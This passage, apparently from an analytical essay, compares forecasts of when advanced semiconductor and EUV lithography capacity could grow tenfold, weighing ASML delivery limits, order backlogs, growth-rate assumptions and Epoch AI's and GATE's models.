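| SK Group's chairman | Memory capacity doubles every five years | About 17 years | About 2043 |
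| SEMI's projection | Advanced capacity grows by 14% a year | About 18 years | About 2044 |
| GATE | Buyers pay whatever the chosen pace costs | Depends on the budget | No single date |

The earliest date would require ASML to deliver 2,475 EUV machines in about five and a half years. Starting from 65 a year, ASML would have to raise output by about 76% a year, even if installation took no time. That is close to the growth rate of American machine-tool shipments from 1939 to 1942. A fab may take only four or five years to build, but toolmakers would have great difficulty equipping ten times as many fabs on that schedule.

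Estimated dates differ mostly because of the assumed growth rate. A tenfold expansion takes 17.6 years at 14% a year, 12.6 years at 20% and 8.8 years at 30%. Raising the rate from 14% to 30% shortens the expansion by almost nine years, while Epoch AI's rule adds only one year. If ASML's output levelled off at the roughly 100 machines a year that Patel expected for 2030, fabs would not have ten times as many EUV machines as today until about 2050.

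The slower rates describe what companies expect under present conditions, so they are weak evidence about what suppliers could do if customers guaranteed to buy all their output. The 30% rate may overstate the growth that can be sustained, because ASML has committed to it for only one year.

Orders in 2026 suggest that Epoch AI's figure for equipment is too low. Niederste-Berg reports in *Neue Bestellungen erst ab 2029* that ASML's EUV capacity is sold out through 2028. An order signed at the end of 2026 would therefore take at least two years to deliver, and upgrading a fab would take nearly three years instead of two. With that change to Epoch AI's table, its rule rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 years per tenfold increase. But the wait grew because the whole industry ordered more machines, so it would be just as long for a buyer whose project was no larger than before.

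ASML's Fouquet described interest in machines for 2030, even though customers can't yet know how much the machines arriving in 2027 will earn. This suggests that customers are also less cautious than Epoch AI assumed. If they turn that interest into firm orders, their projects will overlap, and the total delay should be closer to the one or two years from simple addition than to the four or five in Epoch AI's forecast.

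GATE's prediction of rising costs fits some suppliers better than others. Memory prices jumped in 2026, as GATE predicts when buyers try to expand quickly. TSMC told investors it wanted to avoid such sudden increases, although it expected a long capacity shortage. ASML has also sought higher prices, but not nearly high enough to clear its backlog of orders. The shortages of advanced processors and EUV machines have therefore mostly led to longer waits, which GATE does not model.
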